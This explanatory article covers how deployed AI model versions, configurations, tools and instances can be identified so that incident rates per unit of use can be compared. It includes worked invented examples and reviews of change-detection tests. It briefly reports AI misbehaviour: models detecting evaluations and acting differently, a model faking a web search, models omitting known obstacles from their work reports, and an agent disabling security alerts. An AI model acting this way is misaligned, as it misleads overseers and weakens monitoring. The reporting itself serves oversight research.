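# Tracking deployed AI models by identifier to detect abnormal incident rates

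## What an abnormal incident rate is

A version of an AI model has an abnormal incident rate when it goes wrong more often, for the same amount of use, than comparable versions do, and by more than chance would explain. A company may release several versions of a model in a year, and each handles millions of conversations or tasks, a few of which go wrong. Finding a version with an abnormal rate requires knowing which version was running each time something went wrong and how much people used each version. Both kinds of information depend on identifiers, strings that each refer to exactly one version, running copy or tool.

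The idea is much older than AI. Every aircraft has a tail number that links to its incident and maintenance history, as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes. Serial numbers similarly help identify consumer products in recalls. The paper proposes such identifiers for AI systems, with incidents attached to a single chat session, one dated version or every version of a system. Joint-implant registries go further by comparing designs. They record which model of hip or knee each patient received and which patients later needed another operation, so they can detect a design that fails earlier than the rest. Some registries have formal rules for classifying a design as an outlier. Drug-safety agencies collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but often lack a good figure for how many people took the drug.

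### The basic terms and an invented example

An *incident* is an event that meets a written definition of harm, near-harm or failure involving an AI system. The definition has to be in writing because otherwise two people counting a program's "failures" will count different things. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in sessions, tasks, miles or another unit that suits the system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, so a session in which a program had no permission to delete files doesn't count as exposure for wrongful deletions. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure.

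Suppose a company has six versions of a coding agent in service, a coding agent being an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's behalf. The company counts one kind of incident, a confirmed unauthorised deletion of data. These figures are invented:

| Version | Sessions (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 60 | 5.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 36 | 4.5 |
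| C | 5.0 | 27 | 5.4 |
| D | 2.0 | 19 | 9.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 5 | 10.0 |
| F | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

The *peer group* of a version is the set of versions the company compares it with. In this example, the peer group's established rate is 5 incidents per million sessions. A's rate is exactly that, and it accounts for 60 of the 147 incidents because it had by far the most use. Anyone who sorted the table by incidents would still investigate A first. D has fewer than a third as many incidents as A but almost twice its rate. E has the highest rate, though it is based on only five incidents, and F has had no incidents in only 100,000 sessions.

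A *flag* is a statistical result that marks a version for investigation, but it does not by itself show a defect. If the company flags D, the cause may be the model. But D may also have gone mostly to customers who let it work unattended on live databases, where any of the six versions would have deleted more than it should.

### What a reported count is made of

The table takes for granted that the company hears of every wrongful deletion. In practice nobody sees all incidents, and a reported count is the product of three quantities:

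reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the share of real incidents that someone notices and reports. Thirty reports could come from 10 million sessions at 5 incidents per million with 60% reported, from 5 million sessions at twice that rate with the same share reported, or from 6 million sessions at the original rate with every incident reported. Only in the second case is the version itself worse. Mengesha and colleagues break counts down into the same three factors, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that public incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on use and reporting. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not fully independent, but the arithmetic holds without it.

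The number of incidents can rise while the incident rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in conversations with Americans about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, chatbots encouraged the user or failed to discourage them about 2.4 million times in 2024 and 4 million times in 2025. They estimated that exposure, the total number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects, rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same two years. Failures therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, while the failure rate fell from roughly 60 per hundred conversations to 33.

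Counts based on news reports differed again. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbot risks, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

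The fall in the failure rate is uncertain. It rests almost entirely on figures that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published on how its own models answer hard conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from those figures that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025 and about 8% by the last months of the year, then applied those shares to every chatbot on the market. They give 58.6% weight to the reading that exposure grew while harm per conversation did not, and 9.8% to the reading that both grew. They leave the remaining 31.6% unclassified.

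Dividing by exposure removes only one of the two distortions. Suppose that in the invented example, users notice half of all wrongful deletions by most versions but 95% of those by version D, which comes with a log of every deleted file. A true rate of 10 per million would then appear as 5 for the other versions and 9.5 for D, even though they all behave the same. A version can also look better than it is. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening in pre-release tests. If monitors miss more of what newer versions do, reported rates will drop whether or not the versions have improved.

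Self-driving cars are the best-documented exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore use incidents per mile to check what press reports alone would have suggested.

### How far chance moves a count

Even with perfect reporting, a version with an ordinary incident rate will rarely have exactly the average number of incidents. Version D had 2 million sessions. At the peer group's rate of 5 deletion incidents per million sessions, it would have 10 on average, which is its *expected count*. Each session would have a five-in-a-million chance of an incident, so the actual number could be 8 or 14 by chance alone.

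The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. If μ (the Greek letter mu) stands for the expected count, the probability of exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

where e is the constant 2.718… and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! counts as 1). The formula needs nothing except the expected count, which makes it convenient for rare events, but it rests on two assumptions. Incidents have to be independent, so that one deletion makes another neither more nor less likely. And the underlying rate has to stay fixed over the exposure in question.

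With ten expected incidents, the probability of exactly ten is only 12.5%, compared with 9.0% for seven and 7.3% for thirteen. The count is seven or fewer, or thirteen or more, about 43% of the time. Even with use unchanged, a fixed rate routinely produces swings as large as seven deletions in one period and thirteen in the next, which a manager might well mistake for the agent getting worse. D's actual count of nineteen is well outside this routine variation.

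The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures its typical spread, is the square root of the expected count. For A, with 60 incidents expected, it is about 7.7, or 13% of the expected count. For D it is 3.2, or 32%. For E, with 2.5 expected, it is 1.6, or 63%, so E's rate of 10 per million is much weaker evidence than D's 9.5. F's lack of incidents is weaker evidence still, because its expected count is only 0.5 and a version with an ordinary rate would have no incidents about 61% of the time.

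Incidents are not always independent. One customer's faulty script might start forty sessions and cause a dozen deletions. Counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion, and anyone who ignores it will flag ordinary versions too often.

### Why test results are not enough

Tests before release are usually too small for rare incidents, although developers can give every version the same tasks, unlike in real use. In the invented example, a test of 10,000 sessions would produce an average of 0.05 incidents at the peer group's rate. About 95% of such tests would show no deletions, as would about 90% of tests of a version with double the rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, similarly notes that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations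 will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

Models also often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, and misclassified 5.38% of those from real conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested less often when it wasn't asked. It did so in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend), depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real traffic.

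Safety tests can overstate the trouble a model will cause in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in it than in real use. The results seem to have depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this by experiment, telling an agent only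 that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

A failure rate from a test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in use, and it is hard to know beforehand whether it will be too high or too low. Tests can still help rank models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in this test also tended to do better in real use. How much test awareness changes behaviour is less clear for other developers' models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic says little about how far,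 or in which direction, the behaviour moved.

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by simulating real use. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and learned only by counting cases in real use that the rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which better engineering may reduce.

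### What developers publish by version

Few figures exist for how often individual AI models fail in real use. The main exception is the study by Williams and colleagues, which shows that such figures can be produced and gives them for four successive ChatGPT models. Disallowed hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. For unsafe help with self-harm, the rates were 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. A newer version was thus sometimes worse than the one it replaced, and could be worse on one kind of failure but better on another.

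These are rates of replies that another AI model judged to be bad, and they do not measure how many people were harmed. They also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The study left out business customers, developers who connect to the models through their own software, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Most wrongful deletions like those in the invented example would occur in the excluded traffic.

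OpenAI also publishes individual cases of misbehaviour, such as an agent that switched off security alerts after misreading an instruction, but its December 2026 account of its methods gives no rates. OpenAI warns that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public, and the few laws that require developers to report serious incidents do not require anyone to publish the reports. Outsiders could not fill in even the sessions column of the table above for most models now in service.

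## Deciding what to track and identifying it

Each row of the invented table is a version of one coding agent, but a row could represent something larger or smaller. Version D is a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that runs with particular instructions, inside a customer's software, with tools for reading and deleting files. A fault in any of these can cause a wrongful deletion. Whoever sets up the count has to decide early which of them get identifiers, because the company can't later separate sessions it recorded only as "coding agent".

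### Six levels of tracking

| Level | What one identifier covers | Faults it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | All versions under one product name | A weakness common to the whole line |
| Fixed weights | One trained state of a model | A fault that training introduced |
| Configuration | Weights plus instructions, safeguards, tools and serving settings | A bad instruction, a missing safeguard, a serving error |
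| Application | One product or one customer's installation | Excessive permissions, poor integration |
| Running instance | One session or one long-running agent | A hijacked or malfunctioning copy |
| Tool or tool server | One version of a program that agents call | A defect in the tool, whichever model calls it |

Tracking at a finer level separates more causes, but every split leaves fewer incidents in each row. When all versions of the invented agent are counted together as one family, it has 147 incidents in 27.6 million sessions, or 5.3 per million. That is close to the established rate of 5 per million, so nobody would suspect version D from the family rate, because D had only 7% of the use.

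Splitting the data further soon leaves too few incidents in each group, even for version A, which has the most. If ten configurations shared A's use equally, each would be expected to have 6 incidents, and one with a rate 50% too high would have about 9. An ordinary configuration would have 9 or more about 15% of the time, so the excess would be hard to notice. If 200 customers shared A's use equally, each would be expected to have 0.3 incidents, and about three in four would have none.

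A single running instance almost never has enough incidents to calculate a rate, unless it runs for months. Instance identifiers mainly help investigators find the session behind a complaint and see which configuration it ran in. Incident rates are easier to measure for tools, because several models can use the same tool. If all six versions delete files through the same tool server (a program that offers tools to AI systems), the server's incident count covers all 27.6 million sessions.

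It therefore makes sense to record identifiers at the finest level that is practical for the company and count incidents at a coarser level. Analysts can always merge ten configurations into one version, and they can use statistical methods to pool rows that have too little data to judge alone.

### Why the weights are not enough

Two systems with the same weights can fail at different rates. One example is the pair of models OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A missing file is one such obstacle, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI then gave its coding agent, Codex, instructions that substantially reduce the omissions.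 Developers who call the same models from their own software, through OpenAI's API, write their own instructions and may still see the original rate.

OpenAI also offers GPT-6.2 Astra in a configuration for lawyers, which scores higher than the standard one on a test of legal work. It planned to give a smaller, separately approved group a configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* states that its results came from a special form of access, not the default production configuration. An incident rate calculated for "Astra" as a whole would combine all of these.

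Faults can also arise outside the weights. On three occasions in 2025, X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before a user's message). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the changes were explained as the work of rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Counting incidents by weights alone would have attributed these failures to the model, but an investigator who examined only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

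Models with the same name sometimes behave differently in different products. OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering and agreeable after an update, but *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that this affected the chat interface and never the API.

### Dated names and aliases

The most familiar identifier is a name with a date in it. OpenAI's gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 are both GPT-4, from March and June 2023, but accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June one. Zhang (2026) cites this drop in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter objecting that a review of language models in mental health care pooled results without accounting for such differences. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, agreed in *Authors' Reply* that one label could cover versions that behave differently. They had recorded versions and test dates as the original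 studies reported them, which gave them exact snapshot names for several studies.

A dated name no longer identifies a single version if the provider changes something and keeps the date. Other names have no date. Infobae reports that developers use the names gpt-6.2-astra and gpt-6.2-sol for OpenAI's November 2026 models, and these names don't show whether they will always refer to the same weights. A name that can point to different versions at different times is an *alias*. Aliases are convenient because customers get each new version without changing their own software, but a count of incidents under an alias can combine incidents from different versions.

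Suppose the invented company also offers its agent under the alias "coder-latest", which handles 2 million sessions in June. For the first half of the month it points to an old version with 5 wrongful deletions per million sessions, and after that to a new one with 15. Each handles 1 million sessions. The June report for the alias then shows 20 incidents in 2 million sessions, or 10 per million, a rate that neither version had. In general,

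alias rate = *w* × 15 + (1 − *w*) × 5

where *w* is the new version's share of the sessions. If the switch came late in the month and *w* were 0.2, the alias would have a rate of 7 per million. That means 14 incidents against an expected 10, and chance alone produces 14 or more about 14% of the time, so June would probably pass as an ordinary month. Counted separately, the new version would have 6 incidents in 400,000 sessions, against an expected 2. Chance produces that many less than 2% of the time.

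The alias also distorts the trend. With a switch in mid-June, the monthly rates are 5 in May, 10 in June and 15 in July, which looks like a steady decline in quality. An investigator might look for a gradual cause, such as a change in the customers, when the whole rise happened on one day. To prevent this, the system has to return the exact version behind the alias with every reply, and the log has to keep it.

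### Hashes, signatures and version strings

Downloadable weights can be identified by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file. This is a stronger identifier than a name because anyone who has the file can check it without trusting the publisher. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of its billions of numbers gives a completely different one. But a hash does not show how much two files differ, so converting a model to another file format changes the hash as completely as retraining it does. Users of a hosted model cannot check its hash because they do not have the file.

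Large models usually come as many files. A signed manifest lists these files with their hashes and carries a digital signature made with the publisher's secret key. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way. A valid signature shows that the files came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show which files a server has loaded.

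A company can identify each configuration by writing the model version, instructions, safeguards, tool versions and serving settings into one file and using that file's hash as the identifier. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions then produces a new identifier, so the company also needs a rule for merging configurations that differ only trivially.

Some providers return with each reply a code called a fingerprint, which changes when they alter the software or settings behind a model. OpenAI introduced one in 2023. A fingerprint can show that a model's software or settings have changed even though its name has not, but the provider decides which changes produce a new fingerprint and doesn't have to explain them.

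Tools usually have a version string that their developer chooses, such as 1.4.2. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, a server can report its name and version to the software that connects to it. But a developer can change a tool without updating its version. The tool may also depend on something that has no version, such as a search index that changes every hour while the tool's code stays the same.

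### Fine-tuned copies of open models

People who download open-weight models often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of data. They also compress models or merge several into one. Each result has a new hash, which can't be used to identify the model or models it came from. Model-sharing sites let uploaders declare which base model they used, but usually nobody checks.

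Chan and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned system should have its own identifier, linked to the original's identifier. Most derivatives are used too little to give a meaningful incident rate on their own, but the link lets an analyst add up incidents across all the descendants of one base model and look for a fault they inherited.

Derivatives still need separate identifiers, because fine-tuning for one purpose can change behaviour elsewhere. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, on programming examples, its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed detectably. A base model's good record is therefore only weak evidence about a derivative, even on tasks the extra training didn't cover.

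### IDs for individual AI systems

Chan and colleagues would go further and give an ID to each instance, roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The ID would combine an identifier with attributes, meaning any facts useful to someone dealing with the instance. They suggest an identifier of the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. The first half is the same for all instances of a system and changes when the underlying model does, so the same string could be used to trace a case and to count cases by version.

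An instance's attributes would include a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of the system's incidents, and links to any instances that it created or that created it. A session that a user closes and reopens would keep its ID. If the user regenerates a reply and continues from both replies, each branch would get its own ID.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and floods several websites with faulty requests. Each site can cancel the key it gave the agent, but the keys differ from site to site, and the agent can move on to new ones. If the agent had the same ID on every site, all the complaints to the company running it would cite that ID, and the company could shut the agent down.

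The ID also has to be hard to fake. An attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop attackers from reusing genuine IDs, Chan and colleagues suggest binding each ID to the agent's output, as the C2PA standard binds information about a piece of content's origin to the content itself.

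Users and the companies that run AI systems have little reason to present an ID, so adoption would depend on the parties their agents deal with. Banks or telephone companies could slow requests from agents without one. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. Chan and colleagues compare this with encrypted web connections, which spread without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about unencrypted sites.

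Chan and colleagues also see serious limits to IDs. People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue an ID, and someone with an ID can lend it. The attributes listed with an ID may be out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. If the system were easy to cheat, an innocent user could be accused over a stranger's agent. Long-lived IDs could let businesses track people much as cookies do, and a leaked database could link agents to their users. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, in settings such as financial transactions and contact with real people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

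Standards bodies and companies have since taken up parts of this. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent has a public "card" with its name, version and skills, which the publisher can sign. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST began consulting on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. This work mostly concerns which agents to trust and what to let them do. It helps less with measuring incident rates. The publisher chooses the version number on an agent's card and doesn't have to name the model the agent uses, so the agent could switch to another model and keep the same card.

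### Testing whether a name still refers to the same model

Outsiders can detect some of these silent changes, most directly by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (*PLOS One*, 2026), Wiese put 240 fixed prompts to three models every week for ten weeks. Human raters scored the 7,200 answers without knowing which model had produced them. One model was stable, one improved steadily, and one became clearly less accurate around the sixth week.

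Wiese stresses that this design shows when behaviour changed but not why. The models are also anonymous, so readers cannot compare the dates with a provider's announcements. The model that improved was an open model on public hosting services. Fixed weights don't improve on their own, so the hosts had presumably changed what they served or how they served it. In the model that declined, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 3% and then fell back to 1%. This rise means little, because one unsafe answer among the 40 weekly safety prompts would already be 2.5%. Wiese recommends that every study record the exact identifier that the API returns, with the time and settings of each call.

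Human raters are slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues instead compare the wording of replies from a trusted copy of a model with replies from a provider's endpoint, the address where it serves the model. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over many pairs. The function *k* measures similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of one). If both sources serve the same model, mixed pairs, with one reply from each source, are as similar as pairs from one source, and the MMD is zero on average. Suppose pairs from one source match at 12 of 50 positions and mixed pairs at only 9. Ignoring a scaling factor, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance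 could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the MMD is at least 6.

The test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts with ten replies to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. The test also detected every complete swap between models from different families, and about three-quarters of those between closely related models such as Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B.

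In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao's coauthor Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

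The same test did much worse when Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on smaller models with quantised substitutes. It detected fewer than 20% of the substitutes, and usually close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. They also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software. A pass is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a fail may reflect only a difference in software.

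A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test prompts and use the advertised model for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that handles this partial substitution better. Detection is also complicated by differences between honest providers, which vary in their default instructions and in their settings for how randomly a model picks its words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for this by comparing an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. Such differences tend to shift all the replies together, whereas partial substitution produces individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model.

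Continuous monitoring requires a cheaper test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

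They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four whose responses the paper describes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

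The group's later method, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the model's replies. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally starts its reply the same way every time, but on these prompts it varies between two openings. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the openings disappears. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size.

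Someone counting incidents by name would have to start a new row on that date. These tests don't show whether the new row will have a higher incident rate, since a change in wording may be harmless. They also work through an API, so they would probably have missed the Grok incidents, in which the altered instructions reached users of X.

### Attributing an incident to a model or a tool

When an agent deletes the wrong files, the cause may be the model's decision or a tool the agent used. Suppose an agent requests a list of temporary files from a file tool, the tool wrongly includes a customer's database, and the agent deletes everything on the list. A count by model version alone would attribute the incident to the model. A reviewer who can see the request and the tool's response would find the tool's error, though a more careful model might not have deleted a database listed as a temporary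 file. It is therefore better to record the incident against both the model version and the tool version, and to note separately which one the reviewer thinks went wrong first.

With many incidents, the two identifiers together can separate the causes without a detailed review of each case. These figures are invented and concern two other coding models, X and Y, each with 2 million sessions on each version of a file tool:

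| | File tool 1.4 | File tool 1.5 | Both tool versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8 incidents (4.0 per million) | 24 incidents (12.0 per million) | 32 incidents (8.0 per million) |
| Model Y | 10 incidents (5.0 per million) | 26 incidents (13.0 per million) | 36 incidents (9.0 per million) |

The two models have similar overall incident rates, so comparing them would not reveal a problem. But the rate is 4.5 per million with the old tool and 12.5 per million with the new one, tool 1.5. It rises for both models, which suggests a fault in the new tool. If the rate had risen only for model X, the more likely explanation would be a problem in how X works with the new tool.

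The comparison works only if each model has run with each tool version. If the company had released model Y and tool 1.5 on the same day, and every customer had adopted both at once, two of the four combinations would have no sessions. The incident rate would still have risen, but the company could not have told from the counts whether the model or the tool was responsible. Releasing them a few weeks apart would avoid the problem, if enough sessions took place in between.

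## Counting incidents

The number of incidents recorded depends on what people count as an incident and how they look for them, even when every session has a version identifier. Early cholesterol tests varied so much between laboratories that researchers could not compare populations. Tempest-Walters (2026) recounts in *Toward AI epidemiology* that reliable links between cholesterol and heart disease emerged only after a US government programme had given more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Two versions of an AI model can likewise appear to differ because different teams counted their incidents, or because the teams used different tools or rules.

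### A definition that works for every version

A case definition is the written test reviewers use to decide whether an event counts as an incident. For the invented coding agent, "a confirmed unauthorised deletion of data" is too vague. A fuller definition might be a session in which the command log shows that the agent deleted or overwrote data outside a disposable test environment, and neither the user's instructions nor the customer's settings permitted it.

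Reviewers can check each part of this definition the same way for every version, which they could not do if it depended on how the model or the user reacted. Requiring the agent to admit a mistake would raise the incident rate of versions that admit more of their mistakes, and requiring a complaint would raise the rate of versions with easily readable logs.

The same deletion by an agent may destroy one customer's work and delay another by five minutes, depending on their backups. A company that counts only permanent losses is therefore partly measuring its customers' backups. It is better to define the incident by what the agent did and record the severity separately, for instance as data restored within an hour, restored later or never restored.

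The scale also has to measure the right kind of harm. Abraham and colleagues tried to weight 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity, using ratings from the AI Incident Database that reflected analysts' views of national-security impact. None had the top rating, "severe", although the period included fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Of the three rated "substantial", one concerned a navigation app during a wildfire and another, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

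Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" require actual harm. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. However, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

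Near misses are useful for comparing versions because they are usually more common than harm, so chance affects the comparison less. However, they should be recorded separately from harm. Suppose the company adds a safeguard that blocks most deletions outside the project folder. Completed wrongful deletions will fall even if the model attempts as many as before. The company can measure how often the model attempts them by adding the blocked and completed ones, and how often the whole configuration fails to stop them by counting only the completed ones.

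The definition must also specify when an incident starts and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's part in it began, and the harm has no clear end because many children went into foster care.

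With a coding agent, the fault and the harm may occur under different versions. An agent might write a clean-up script on 3 June that deletes a database on 10 June, after the customer has moved to a new version. If the company used the date of the harm, it would wrongly attribute the incident to the new version. It should therefore record the version that took the faulty action, and keep the dates of the action and the harm in separate fields. When an agent runs for weeks, the company also needs to split the run into shorter sessions for counting, perhaps one per day. Otherwise a version that customers use for long jobs could make many wrongful deletions that count as one incident.

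Two reviewers can test the definition by classifying the same sessions without seeing which version was running. If they often disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Recurring failures and variants

A single fault can cause the same failure thousands of times. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether these failures should count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database classifies them as "variants", a category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

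Their example is a facial recognition system at a checkpoint. If it repeatedly misidentified people, each case after the first would be a variant, and editors would not have to investigate every one from scratch. A variant's identifier has the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, so AIID:12.7 would refer to variant 7 of incident 12 in the AI Incident Database. The namespace shows who assigned the number, which would let several countries' databases use the same scheme.

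Counting only the first case of each failure suits a database that describes kinds of failure and has few editors. To calculate an incident rate, the company has to count the variants too, because its exposure figure includes every session in which the failure could have recurred. Otherwise, old versions would have most of the incidents, and a new version could repeat their faults every day and still appear to have none. The identifier also has no place for the model version, so each variant needs a separate field for it.

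The link between variants is still useful because it shows which incidents are not independent. Suppose eight of version D's 19 deletions came from one customer's faulty script. With 10 deletions expected, the probability of 19 or more by chance is less than 1%. If those eight count as one incident, D has 12, and the probability of 12 or more by chance is about 30%. The expected count might also fall if other versions' incidents included similar clusters. The full count is right for measuring harm, because the customer did lose data eight times, but the eight deletions provide little more evidence about the model than one would.

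### What each source misses

| Source | What it tends to miss | How it can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Failures that resemble normal work or develop over several steps | A version's writing style changes the number of alerts |
| User complaints | Harm that users do not notice or do not mind | Versions with clearer logs attract more complaints |
| Staff review | Almost everything outside the sessions staff read | Staff may look harder at a new version |
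| Mandatory reports | Events below the legal threshold, including many near misses | Versions in regulated uses generate more reports |
| Press databases | Minor, private or repetitive failures | Famous and newly released models get more coverage |

The best evidence on how much automatic monitoring misses comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms in generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in other cloud services.

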